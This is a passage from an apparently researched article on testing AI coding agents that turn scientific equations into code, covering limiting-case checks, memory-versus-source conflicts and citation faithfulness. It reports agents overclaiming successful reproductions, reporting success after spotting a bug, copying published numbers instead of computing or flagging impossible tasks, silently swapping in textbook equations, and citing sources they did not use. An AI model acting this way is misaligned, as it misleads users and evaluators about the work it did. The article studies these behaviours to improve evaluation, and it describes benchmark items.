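| The units match | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| The tower should increase the distance | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Horizontal throw from the tower: should give 28.6 m | 28.6 m | **NaN** | **20.2 m** | **9.1 m** |

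Every version passes the ground-level test, because all three errors are in a term that vanishes when h is zero. The test still looks sensible, because textbooks give its answer as v² sin 2θ / g.

The horizontal throw catches all three. Its correct answer is easy to work out without the full formula. A ball takes √(2h/g), or 1.43 seconds, to fall 10 metres, and travels 28.6 metres sideways in that time. With the wrong sign, the program takes the square root of a negative number, for which NumPy returns NaN and Python's own square-root function raises an exception. For the throw at 45 degrees, the same bug raises no exception and gives a believable 23.2 metres.

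However, the horizontal throw cannot detect an error in the first v sin θ, because that term is zero when the angle is zero. The ground-level test can. If the agent left the term out, its code would return 20.4 metres instead of 40.8. In a good set of tests, every term therefore affects the result of at least one test.

The height of the tower affects whether a test catches the error, as the width of the pendulum's swing does. Without the factor of 2, the program is off by 8 percent for a 10-metre tower but by only about 1 percent for a 1-metre platform, and a 5 percent tolerance would accept the smaller error.

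### What different checks can catch

Setting the height to zero tests a limiting case, in which a general formula should reduce to a simpler one. Such tests take little effort, and they work best when the limit keeps the doubtful term and removes others. In the nuclear physics task, for example, switching off the interaction between particles would have been a poor test, because the agent's simplified program might well have passed it.

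Dimensional analysis checks that both sides of an equation have the same units and that the code adds only quantities with the same units. It detects the missing g because 2h is a length and can't be added to v² sin² θ, which is a speed squared. It can't detect a wrong sign or a missing factor of 2, since neither changes the units. The missing i in PRBench and the SciCode error of halving a time step twice would pass the check for the same reason.

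A known value can come from an exact solution, a published table or an independent calculation, but it needs to depend on the part of the code in doubt. In the nuclear physics task, the binding energy and size were weak tests because the simplified equation also gave roughly correct values for them, whereas the energies of individual particles depend strongly on the parts that the agent had left out. In the pulse-shaping task, a check on the pulse's total energy would pass without fftshift because swapping the halves of an array does not change the sum of its values. Checking that a simple test pulse peaks at time zero would catch the missing fftshift.

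The known value must also be independent of the code. If an agent calculates the expected distance with its own faulty formula, the two values will agree perfectly. You et al. call this circular self-verification, and it was a typical lapse in rigour among GPT-6 Astra's failures. For the ball, the agent could instead simulate the flight in small time steps, using only gravity and the starting velocity. The simulation would give a distance close to 49.1 metres and expose all three errors.

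Evaluators can also grade intermediate quantities. For the throw at 45 degrees from the tower, they could ask for the flight time, which is 3.47 seconds, as well as the distance. If a program gets the time right but the distance wrong, the mistake is in the horizontal part. Grading both quantities lets evaluators locate errors, give credit for the rest of the work, and catch two errors that cancel in the final answer.

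*PAPERBENCHX* applies this idea to whole research papers, with a median of 38 separately scored criteria per task. In a task on light passing through a layered grating, for example, the criteria cover the six layers of the simulated structure, the balance of incoming and outgoing power, and whether the result holds on a finer grid. The evaluators delete the agent's results, rerun its program, and grade only the new output. This catches results that the submitted code cannot regenerate, but a script with a decay curve typed into it would draw the same curve again, so the graders also require the raw output behind every reported number.

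### Agents that skip the check

The paper itself often contains a known value that an agent could use. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) examined how often agents fail to do so. Its benchmark consists of 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025, with one result to reproduce from each. Four agents each attempted every paper once, and a language model graded the attempts from logs and output files. The grader confirmed 73 of the 400 attempts as successful reproductions, whereas the agents had claimed 128.

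The best agent reproduced 41 percent of the results when a paper's code, data and trained models had all been released. The figure was 27 percent when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15 percent when it also had to write the code. The benchmark left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the strongest agents would do.

The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write some or all of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In one such attempt, the agent had to reach 65.9 percent accuracy with a new training method. The paper also reported 61.4 percent for a standard method, but the agent's version of it reached only 54.2 percent, which suggested a basic fault, such as one in the data handling or the training loop. The agent printed both numbers side by side, carried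 on, and ended at 40.8 percent with the new method.

Agents that successfully rebuilt a method usually tested the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before starting the compute-heavy runs. Small trial runs made less difference, appearing in 62 percent of successful attempts and 49 percent of failed ones. That makes sense, because a trial run mainly shows that a program runs. Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their computing allowance on average, so lack of computing time was not the obstacle.

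This does not prove that a check would have rescued the 63 attempts. The two stronger agents skipped it 20 times and the two weaker ones 43 times, so skipping checks may partly be a sign of a weaker agent. But in some attempts, a check did make the difference. In one, the original program accepted a setting called gamma but never passed it on, so it trained with the default of 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.9 and gave no error message. The agent found this by reading the code, and after the repair its average score was 98.90, compared with 98.89 in the paper.

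In another attempt, the paper's new method never switched on because a comparison in the code contained a misspelling. After correcting it, the agent confirmed that the model's outputs now differed from those of the ordinary version. Any agent can test its own code this way. If adding a term to an equation doesn't change the output, the program is probably not using the term.

An agent can find an error and then ignore it. Qwen3.6-27B got the same result, 2.8574 percent, with an option on and off. It worked out that the program treated the word "False" as true, so the option was always on. It still reported the result as a successful reproduction of the paper's figure for the option off, 3.25 percent.

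### Making the check compulsory

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, tried to prevent such lapses by building checks into the process. Their agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, must list the claims of the paper it is replicating as targets and state in advance what would count as a match for each. It must also record the code, settings and passages of the paper that each result is based on. Separate software inspects these records, and the agent cannot finish until every target has passed.

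In the study, published in July 2026, the agent worked through four papers three times each, without the original code. All 12 attempts finished, and all 158 targets were marked as matched. During these attempts, the agent replaced 25 runs with corrected ones, 21 of them for two papers on neural networks that solve physics equations.

The software checked that a comparison existed and met the agent's own standard, but not that the standard was strict enough. Hans and Bilionis therefore checked 39 numerical results against fixed error limits based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Thirty-seven were within the limits. One solution of the Schrödinger equation had an error of 4.8 percent against a limit of 1 percent, and one coefficient in the equations of fluid flow was off by 16.4 percent against a limit of 10 percent. The agent had marked both as matched. An evaluator can avoid this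 by setting the limits before the agent starts.

Hans and Bilionis did not run the same agent without the compulsory checks, so their results don't show how much the checks contributed to its success. Three of the four papers date from 2016 and 2017 and introduced methods that are now widely used and have many public implementations. GPT-5.4's training data probably included such code, and the model may have relied on it when turning the papers' equations into programs.

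## When memory and source disagree

If an agent remembers the same equation that the source document contains, correct code does not show whether it used its memory or the document. The clearest test is a conflict, where the two equations differ and the code's result depends on which one the agent used. Such conflicts are also common in practice, since people often give an agent a document because their version of an equation is not the usual one.

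### Two accidental conflicts

Problem 54 of SciCode, a research-programming benchmark, is to write a program that calculates how a substance spreads out while a flow carries it along. The flow is strong (a = 200) and the spreading is weak (κ = 1), which tends to produce false ripples in simple numerical methods. A technique called SUPG suppresses the ripples by adding a term to the equation's weak form, the result of multiplying the equation by simple test functions and integrating. Additional terms, named after the mathematician Nitsche, impose the boundary values.

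The problem statement specified an unusual weak form, but the three models that Hu and colleagues studied, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, silently replaced it with the textbook combination of SUPG and Nitsche terms. The models kept to the unusual form when the background text repeated it at the coding step, so they were able to implement it. Perhaps they were no longer using the problem statement by the time they wrote the code, but that would not explain why all three used the textbook form.

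In the original benchmark, an agent could also fail this problem by following the document. The strength of the SUPG term depends on the Péclet number, which compares flow with spreading across one element of the grid. The document gave this number as |a|h/2κ, where h is the element length, but the reference solution fixed it at 200. For elements of length 1/32, the formula gives 3.1, which makes the usual SUPG term about 31 percent weaker than a value of 200 does. Hu and colleagues found eight defects in this problem and compared the models on the corrected version.

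Qiu and colleagues describe a notation conflict in PRBench, their benchmark of physics papers. One task comes from lattice quantum chromodynamics, in which physicists calculate the behaviour of quarks on a grid of points in space and time. The source paper's equations use the quark mass, but the agent used the hopping parameter κ, as modern software libraries do.

That substitution need not have caused an error. In a common formulation, κ = 1/(2m + 8), where m is the quark mass in grid units, so a program can use either quantity if it converts correctly. But the paper also contains the symbol k, which stands for the string tension, a measure of the force that holds quarks together. Physicists now usually write it as σ. The agent found k in the right place but relied on memory for its meaning and took it to be κ. Its program therefore mixed incompatible quantities, which led to systematic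 errors.

These two cases show that models from 2026 make this kind of mistake, but not how often.

### Planting a false answer

To measure how often a model answers from memory instead of from a source, researchers give it documents that contradict what it remembers. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Six models first answered without a document, which showed what they remembered. They then answered with the original document and with versions in which the researchers had changed the answer. The researchers made numbers up to ten times larger or smaller, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar or absurd ones.

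| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right | Kept to memory when only memory was right | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |

In the remaining cases the models gave some other answer. They followed the document less often when the change to its value was large, and more often when their confidence in their own answer had been low. Asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o gave 20 mg from memory. It followed the document when the document gave the true value of 30 mg or an altered value of 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

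ClashEval counts following a false document as an error. A source test would count the same behaviour as a success, so GPT-4o, which did worse than Claude Opus on ClashEval, would do better on a source test. The evaluator has to decide which behaviour the task calls for.

### Code that contradicts the documentation

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, applied this design to programming. They had three small Llama 3 models solve Python exercises and recorded the functions each solution used. Then they gave the model the same exercise with an added sentence saying that Python had removed one of those functions. The 8-billion-parameter model still used the function in 83 percent of cases. When the sentence also named a replacement, the model used only the old function in 52 percent of cases, only the new one in 26 percent, and both in 14 percent.

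These statements were all false, and the replacement functions did not exist. Ignoring them may have been reasonable, since code that calls a nonexistent function fails. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When LLMs Lag Behind* by using 270 real changes to Python libraries. They chose eleven models whose training data ended before the changes, and gave them either a short description of each change or the description plus the function's full documentation.

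| | Description only | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that adopted the change at least partly | 74.6% | 92.9% |
| Share of those programs that ran | 42.6% | 66.4% |

Changes to an existing function's name, arguments or return type were the hardest. With documentation, 87.1 percent of the programs adopted such a change, but only 58.2 percent of those ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function creates a stronger conflict than a completely new function does.

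The researchers then told the models to reason step by step and check their code against the documentation. Among programs that adopted the change, this raised the share that ran to about 74 percent. Of the 2,970 programs, 195 did not adopt the change. A model that sorted the errors classified about 32 of these as using only the old function and about 82 as ignoring the change in some other way. Another 781 programs adopted the change but did not run, most often because of wrong arguments. The models therefore rarely returned outright to the old version, and much more often made mistakes in the details of the new one.

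Bae and colleagues may have found so much more resistance because they tested different models, but the sources also differed. A single sentence that contradicts what a model has learned about Python is weaker evidence than a page of documentation with arguments and examples. Problem 54 also supports the explanation based on sources, since the models there followed the unusual equation once it was next to the code they had to write.

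### Giving a familiar word a new meaning

The string tension error involved a definition, and two studies from 2026 isolate this kind of conflict. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts that redefine a familiar term, such as by saying that a logic gate labelled NAND behaves as an AND gate. Three leading models each got three to six of 30 such items wrong. Thota and colleagues point out that a model can repeat the same error, so asking it again may not expose the mistake.

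NAND and AND give opposite outputs for every input, so any test input shows which meaning the model used. Two versions of an equation are usually harder to tell apart.

A word's familiar meaning can interfere even when the model answers correctly. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave small open models prompts that defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". He compared the probability of "forest", the answer under the new definition, with that of "hospital", the familiar association. As a control, he gave the same definition to a word not strongly associated with either answer, such as "class".

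With "class", one model assigned "forest" a probability about 19 million times that of "hospital". With "doctor", the factor was only about 3,000. The model would have passed an ordinary test in both cases, but the old meaning of "doctor" had removed much of the margin. Average interference was positive in all eleven models and variants that Wang tested. In three of his four groups of words, interference was greater where the familiar association was stronger.

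### From facts and functions to equations

None of these experiments had an agent implement an equation from a scientific paper, and most of the models in them are small or old. Some of the findings should still apply.

Models are probably more likely to follow memory over a source when an equation is familiar, as studies of other material have found. When Bae and colleagues contradicted what Llama 3 8B knew about capital cities, the model kept to its memory 99 percent of the time, compared with only 9 percent for Olympic medal winners, which it knew less well. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues similarly found in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* that models fell back on their own meanings for labels more in general tasks than in specialised ones. Models should therefore confuse memory with the source mostly on well-known equations that exist in several versions. They have less to confuse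 with the source when they don't know a formula, and even the best model in the audit of 118 research formulas recalled fewer than half.

Models do not generally ignore what they read. Researchers at Caltech gave models definitions that did not fit the task, such as a definition of hate speech for labelling toxic comments in general. The models labelled fewer comments as toxic, as the narrower definition required.

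An equation has several parts, however, and an agent can take some from the document and others from memory. ClashEval asked models directly for the altered value, and they accepted small changes most readily. In the software study, models had to get many details right at once, when only one of them might have changed, and small changes caused the most trouble. Writing code for an equation is more like the task in the software study.

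A call to a removed software function stops the program with an error message, which may send the agent back to the documentation, but code that uses an outdated equation runs without an error.

### Choosing inputs that separate the versions

A conflict test works only if the two equations give clearly different results for the chosen inputs. Let f be the value from the document's version and g the value from the remembered one. With a relative tolerance t, a grader accepts anything within t|f| of f, and would accept anything within t|g| of g if the other version were the reference. The two ranges do not overlap if

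|f − g| > t(|f| + |g|)

For positive values with f greater than g, the ranges are separate if the bottom of f's range, f(1 − t), is greater than the top of g's range, g(1 + t). Rearranging this inequality gives the condition.

The two versions of the CKD-EPI kidney equation show how much this matters. For men with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL and a tolerance of 5 percent:

| Age | 2021 version (f) | 2009 version without race term (g) | Gap | Gap at which g fails | Gap for separate ranges |
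|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63.8 | 61.6 | 2.2 (3.5%) | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 53.0 | 49.9 | 3.1 (5.8%) | 2.6 | 5.1 |

The old version of the equation gives a passing answer for the younger man, so an agent that uses it would appear to follow the 2021 article on a benchmark with mostly young patients.

Even for the older man, the ranges overlap. An answer of 51 is within 5 percent of both versions' results, so it does not show which version the agent used. More seriously, an agent can pass even if it mixes the versions. If it takes every coefficient from the 2021 article except the age factor, which it remembers as 0.993, it gets 50.5, which is above the grader's lower limit of 50.3.

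Lowering the tolerance works much better than choosing a different patient. The ranges of accepted answers stop overlapping below about 1.8 percent for the man of 30 and just under 3 percent for the man of 60, so a tolerance of 1 percent is enough for both. Since the inputs are given and the calculation involves no chance, there is little reason to allow more. Choosing a different patient hardly helps because, at this creatinine level, a man would have to be about 110 years old before the two versions differed enough to tell apart with a 5 percent tolerance. For a man of 71 with a creatinine of 0.5, both versions give 109.0.

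### Altering an equation

A model may remember both equations in a real pair, so an agent that uses the 2021 kidney equation may have read it in the document or known it already. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by changing the document's equation to a version that exists nowhere else.

The evaluator should first run a recall test several times to confirm that the agent remembers the standard equation, because otherwise the altered document may not conflict with the agent's memory. The alteration has to be carried through the whole document, including tables and worked examples, or the document will contradict itself. It should also be believable. ClashEval's results suggest that a model will distrust a wildly wrong value, and a careful agent would be right to do so. One way to make the alteration believable is to change something that the document has the authority to decide, such as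 a hospital's own scoring rule, or to present the equation as a fit to a particular set of data.

Suppose the agent remembers that an animal's resting energy use, in kilocalories a day, is 70 × M^0.75, where M is its mass in kilograms. The evaluator writes a paper about an invented group of desert mammals, for which the fitted exponent is 0.71. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the choice of animal decides whether the test works:

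| Mass | Document (0.71) | Memory (0.75) | Gap | Gap for separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 70 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 kg | 359 | 394 | 35 | 38 |
| 100 kg | 1,841 | 2,214 | 372 | 203 |

The grader can now record three outcomes instead of two: the answer matches the document, the remembered equation, or neither. An answer of 2,214 for the largest animal is strong evidence that the agent used the remembered exponent. An answer of 5,000 suggests some other mistake, and counting it as a return to memory would exaggerate the agent's bias toward the textbook exponent.

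A wrong answer may also mean that the agent never noticed the altered exponent. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem by adding a comprehension check. They gave models familiar tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. GPT-4 did consistently worse on the altered tasks. For the comprehension check, they asked a much simpler question about the new rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20).

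For the desert mammals, the evaluator can ask the agent in a separate run which exponent the paper reports. If the agent answers 0.71 but its code contains 0.75, it can find the right number but did not use it. Asking in the same run would draw the agent's attention to the exponent, much as the repeated equations did in problem 54.

The evaluator can also use Wang's neutral control, putting the same formula into a second paper under an unfamiliar name, with new symbols and an invented quantity. If the agent implements the formula correctly there but uses 0.75 for the paper on energy use, the familiar equation is evidently influencing it. If it fails on both papers, the formula may just be too hard for it to find or code.

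### When the source is wrong

One objection to a strict source test is that documents contain errors. An agent that faithfully copied an error would score higher than one that recognised the mistake, even though copying it helps nobody.

SciCode's problem 28 is a real example. It concerns a laser beam that is brightest in the middle and fades smoothly towards the edge. According to Hu and colleagues, the original background text had two errors in the formula for the beam. A minus sign was missing before the term arctan(z/f), so the term multiplied the next expression instead of shifting the phase of the light wave. The text also gave the beam's radius at the focal planes as 2√w₀ instead of √2 × w₀, where w₀ is the radius at the narrowest point.

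For a beam with w₀ = 1 mm, the correct radius is 1.41 mm. The garbled formula gives 2 mm if the program works in millimetres and 63 mm if it works in metres. A physical quantity cannot depend on the choice of unit, so an agent could have recognised the error without remembering the right formula. However, even an agent that knew the physics perfectly would not have passed, because no standard method reproduces the original reference answer for that step.

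The audit found several other faulty formulas in SciCode's texts, and simple checks expose many of them:

| Problem | Text as printed | Correct version | What gives the error away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, laser beam | Radius 2√w₀ | √2 × w₀ | The result depends on the unit of length |
| 58, mass of a star within radius r | dm/dr = 4πr³μ | dm/dr = 4πr²μ | The right side is a mass, the left a mass per length |
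| 54, points for numerical integration | ±0.6 | ±0.775 | The integral of x² from −1 to 1 comes out as 0.4 instead of 0.667 |
| 9, solving equations by repeated correction | No (1 − ω)x term | Includes (1 − ω)x | With ω = 2/3, the formula changes a correct solution of 3 into 2 |

When a document differs from memory, these checks help an agent tell an error from an unusual but valid choice, because a valid variant normally has consistent units and behaves properly in simple cases. The exponent of 0.71 for desert mammals, for example, would pass. The checks can't reveal a misprinted empirical coefficient, such as a wrong age factor in the kidney equation, so the agent needs memory or a second source to catch one.

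A fixed rule such as "always trust the document" or "always trust memory" will therefore fail somewhere. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put this in mathematical form. If a share π of documents is right, the average score S of any fixed rule is

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its score when all documents are right and S(0) its score when all are wrong. This is a straight line. Someone who knows π can choose the best rule for each situation, and so does at least as well as any one rule at every value of π. For an equation from a checked clinical guideline, π is close to 1. For text that a program has extracted from an old PDF, it may be much lower.

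Pham and Tran tested this with factual questions, changing only the information supplied with each question. When that information was wrong, two models gave the right answer to only 8 and 12 percent of the questions they could answer correctly without it. They declined to answer some of the others. When Pham and Tran had the models first write short notes on what they knew, then answer with the notes in view, the figures rose to 67 and 32 percent.

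The same approach might work for equations. An agent could write down the equation it remembers, open the document, and compare the two. That would make discrepancies easier to spot, but it might also bias the agent toward the textbook version, so an evaluator should check whether agents become less faithful to correct documents.

### Scoring obedience and reporting separately

An agent can implement the equation as written and report the discrepancy, so it doesn't have to choose between copying an error and silently correcting it, as the objection assumes. For the laser beam, it could write the function with 2√w₀, as the task requires, and tell the user that the units are inconsistent, that the standard formula has √2 × w₀, and how much the result would change. The user can then decide which formula to use. Pham and Tran's system does something similar with facts, by stating both what the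 document contains and what the model remembers before it commits to an answer.

This reply is convincing for research code, where someone reproducing a paper needs to know what the printed equation gives. It is weaker for code that will act on its own. If a document contains a drug conversion factor that is one-eighteenth of the correct value, as one calculator in MedCalc-Bench did, an agent should probably ask before delivering a working function. The task therefore has to specify whether the user wants the document's equation or a safe result, and what the agent should do if it can't provide both.

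An evaluator can give one score for using the document's equation and another for reporting the discrepancy:

| Equation in the code | Discrepancy reported | Follows the source | Reports the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Document's | No | Pass | Fail |
| Remembered | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Remembered | No | Fail | Fail |

The last row describes what the three models did in problem 54. An agent in the third row has also disobeyed the instruction, but the user knows about it and can undo the change. A single score for following the source would not distinguish an agent in the third row from one in the last row.

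The reporting score must also include documents without errors, because otherwise an agent could get full marks by reporting an error in every document. Suppose a test contains 20 documents with a planted error and 20 with a correct but unusual equation. An agent that reports an error in 15 of the faulty documents and 4 of the correct ones has a hit rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate gives a score of 55 points. An agent that reports an error in all 40 documents scores zero, because both rates are 100 percent.

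An agent raises a false alarm when it claims that a sound equation is wrong. Noting that the equation differs from the usual one should not count, since that is true and may be useful. The evaluator should also decide in advance where the agent has to report a discrepancy, because the user will probably see a warning in the final message but may miss a comment on line 200 of the code.

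## What shows that a correct answer came from the source

In most real tasks, the source document and the agent's memory agree, so a correct answer could have come from either. Evaluators then need other evidence that the agent used the document.

If a log of the agent's actions shows that it never opened the file, and the text was not in the prompt, the equation did not come from the document. But opening the file, or having the text in the prompt, does not show that the agent used it. In SciCode's problem 54, three models did not use the equation in their prompt.

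An agent can also get the right answer from a paper without using the equation, because papers print their results. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReplicationBench*, masked the key numbers in astrophysics papers and asked agents to reproduce the results. When they left the numbers in, some agents scored 15 to 20 percent higher or more by copying them, often after several failed attempts at the calculation.

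*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect. Ten of its 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so. Claude Code and Codex did this every time when they weren't given the original paper. When they were given it, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90 percent, because the agents tended to report the number printed in the paper instead of saying that the task was impossible.

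### Correct citations and faithful ones

An agent may add a comment to its code that cites a table as the source of a coefficient. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, explain why this is weak evidence that the agent used the table. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also refer to a document that the model retrieved and that causally influenced the statement.

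Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model instead answers from memory and then searches for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation, it may cite the same document. The citation is then correct but unfaithful, and nobody can tell this from the output.

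Researchers tested whether irrelevant words could make a model cite a passage. They gave Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations, questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then copied a short phrase from the model's answer, usually two to four tokens, onto the end of a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

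These rates do not show how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison, using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, 79 to 90 percent of the answers cited the altered passage somewhere, compared with 100 percent without them, because the researchers had picked passages that the model already cited.

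The clearest results come from passages that the model had retrieved but not cited for the claim, so the citation rate without planting is zero. Planting four words in such a passage moved the citation to it for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the planting, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, cited no more faithfully.

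A citation that moves in this way is unreliable, but the answer may still have come from a document, since the model was given the article about Ledger both times. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the answer itself came from. They replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere it occurred in the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have taken it from memory. This happened for 1.2 percent of claims with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3 percent with the 14-billion-parameter version, and 15.7 percent with Llama 3.1 8B.

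As in ClashEval, how often a model relied on memory depended on the size of the change. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the rate was 4.6 percent when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3 percent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.

The four larger models cited a source for 89 to 100 percent of the claims they had made from memory, about as often as for their other claims. Abbas and colleagues then tested whether an automatic checker, which judges whether a passage supports a claim, could separate the remembered claims from the rest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the checker scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, although none of the cited passages still contained the remembered value. In ordinary use, with unaltered passages, even a perfect checker would fail, because the passage would usually agree with what the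 model remembered.

The best detectors compared the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages, and scored about 0.79. Abbas and colleagues conclude that this comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used. The detectors also produce too many false alarms. If 8 of 100 claims come from memory, a detector that catches three quarters of them and wrongly flags a quarter of the rest would flag 6 remembered claims and 23 that came from the document.

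All these experiments used factual questions, and most used small models. None tested citations in code, where an agent can just as easily write an equation from memory and then add a comment that cites the paper.

### Giving an agent the abstract or the whole paper

An evaluator can also use the paired design to test how much a whole paper helps. In *ReproBAIT*, published in October 2026, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the organisation SecureBio asked agents to rebuild published machine-learning tools for biology. They gave the agent only the abstract of the tool's paper in one condition, and the full paper with its supplement in the other. In both conditions, the agent had the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and no internet access except to install software packages.

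The fidelity score is the performance of the agent's tool as a percentage of the released tool's performance on the same measure. Four agents each made three attempts at each of three tools in each condition, 72 in all.

For ProteinMPNN, a tool from 2022, mean fidelity rose from 84.5 percent with the abstract to 92.2 percent with the paper, and all four agents improved. For a second tool, whose code is not public, the agents already matched the original with only the abstract, and the mean fell by 1.1 points with the paper. The researchers call this task saturated, meaning that it left almost no room to improve and so could not show whether the paper helped. Results for the third tool, RFdiffusion3, varied too much between attempts for a comparison.

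The 7.7-point gain on ProteinMPNN came from having the rest of the paper. It is less clear how the agents reached 84.5 percent with only the abstract. They may have remembered the paper or its public code, which the prompt encouraged by also giving the paper's title, first author, journal and year. They may instead have relied on general knowledge of machine learning, since they could use any design. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101 percent with the abstract alone, slightly better than the released tool on that measure.

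The study tests whole methods rather than single equations. A tool like this depends on the equations in the paper and on how the agent prepares the data, designs the network and trains it. An agent could get one equation wrong and make up for it elsewhere. Even when agents had the full paper, the instructions did not require them to follow its methods, so a high score does not show that an agent took any particular equation from the text.

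Giving an agent a paper in stages can narrow down which part of it helps. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes five conditions for reproducing the 2014 study of immigration and social policy. They start with the research question alone, then add the statistical methods, the published results, the code, and the full package. An evaluator could do the same with an equation, supplying first its name, then the definitions of its symbols, and then the equation itself.

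### Looking for traces of memory

Muthupandiyan and colleagues also looked for direct signs of recall. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did, for details of the original tool that were not in the supplied material. They told it to ignore the tool's name and standard design choices. A case counted as clear if the agent accurately reproduced several non-obvious details. Claude found 7 clear and 17 suggestive cases in the 72 attempts.

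Second, they compared the agents' code with the original code, where it was public. They measured how much of an agent's code lay in stretches of at least 25 consecutive tokens that exactly matched the original. All seven clear cases were for ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied tool of the three:

| Agent | Supplied | Mean fidelity | Clear signs of recall | Suggestive signs | Code overlap |
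|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Abstract | 101.0% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paper | 109.5% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Abstract | 82.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paper | 90.5% | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Abstract | 87.1% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Paper | 92.0% | 3 of 3 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Abstract | 67.9% | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.0% |
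| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Paper | 76.7% | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.2% |

The two checks sometimes disagree. Qwen3.8 showed suggestive signs of recall in five of its six attempts but had almost no overlapping code. An agent can remember how a tool works and still write different code, so low overlap does not rule out recall. The transcript check, in contrast, may overcount recall. Across all three tools, it flagged 14 of the 36 attempts with the paper and 10 of the 36 without it, so the judge may have mistaken some details that agents had just read for remembered ones.

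GPT-5.6 Sol is the most puzzling case. With only the abstract, it reached 82 percent, yet it showed no sign of recall in either check. Either general skill was enough, or it relied on memory that the checks didn't detect.

To measure how much recall contributed, Muthupandiyan and colleagues would need to know how the same agent would have scored if it had never seen the paper or the code. They had no such agent and no access to the models' training data. Meeus and colleagues could make that kind of comparison for memorised functions because they had earlier versions of their models. Comparing the three tools does not isolate the effect of recall either, because the tools differ in complexity and subject as well as age. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore describe their results as moderate evidence of memorisation for ProteinMPNN and leave open how much recall contributed.

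### Failing to recognise a paper

An agent that has memorised a paper might be able to identify it from its data and code. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with 54 social-science papers. They removed names, titles and other clues from each paper's data and code, then asked Claude Code and Codex for the paper's title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code got all four right for six papers (11.1 percent), and Codex for none. Claude Code gave the exact title for 18.5 percent and the right year for 48.1 percent. Codex mostly answered that it did not know.

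The researchers also asked the agents to reproduce results from the same material. Claude Code got 93.4 percent of these tasks right and Codex 62.1 percent, including many from papers they could not name. This is good evidence that they were not reciting published results. However, they had the original code and mainly had to get it running, so they had little need to remember an equation.

An agent that cannot name a paper may still know its equation. Many people know E = mc², but few could give the title of the 1905 paper it comes from. A model may have learned an equation from a textbook, a later article or someone's code without ever seeing the original paper. Or it may have seen the paper but remember the equation better than the title, because other authors repeated the equation more often. Alizadeh and colleagues note that their test does not rule out partial exposure to a study during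 training.

Recognising a paper from its data is a different task from writing an equation when given its name. Codex was also allowed to decline, so it may have given some of its many "unknown" answers when it could have guessed correctly. To test whether an agent remembers an equation, an evaluator should therefore ask it to write the equation, as in the recall audit of 118 formulas.

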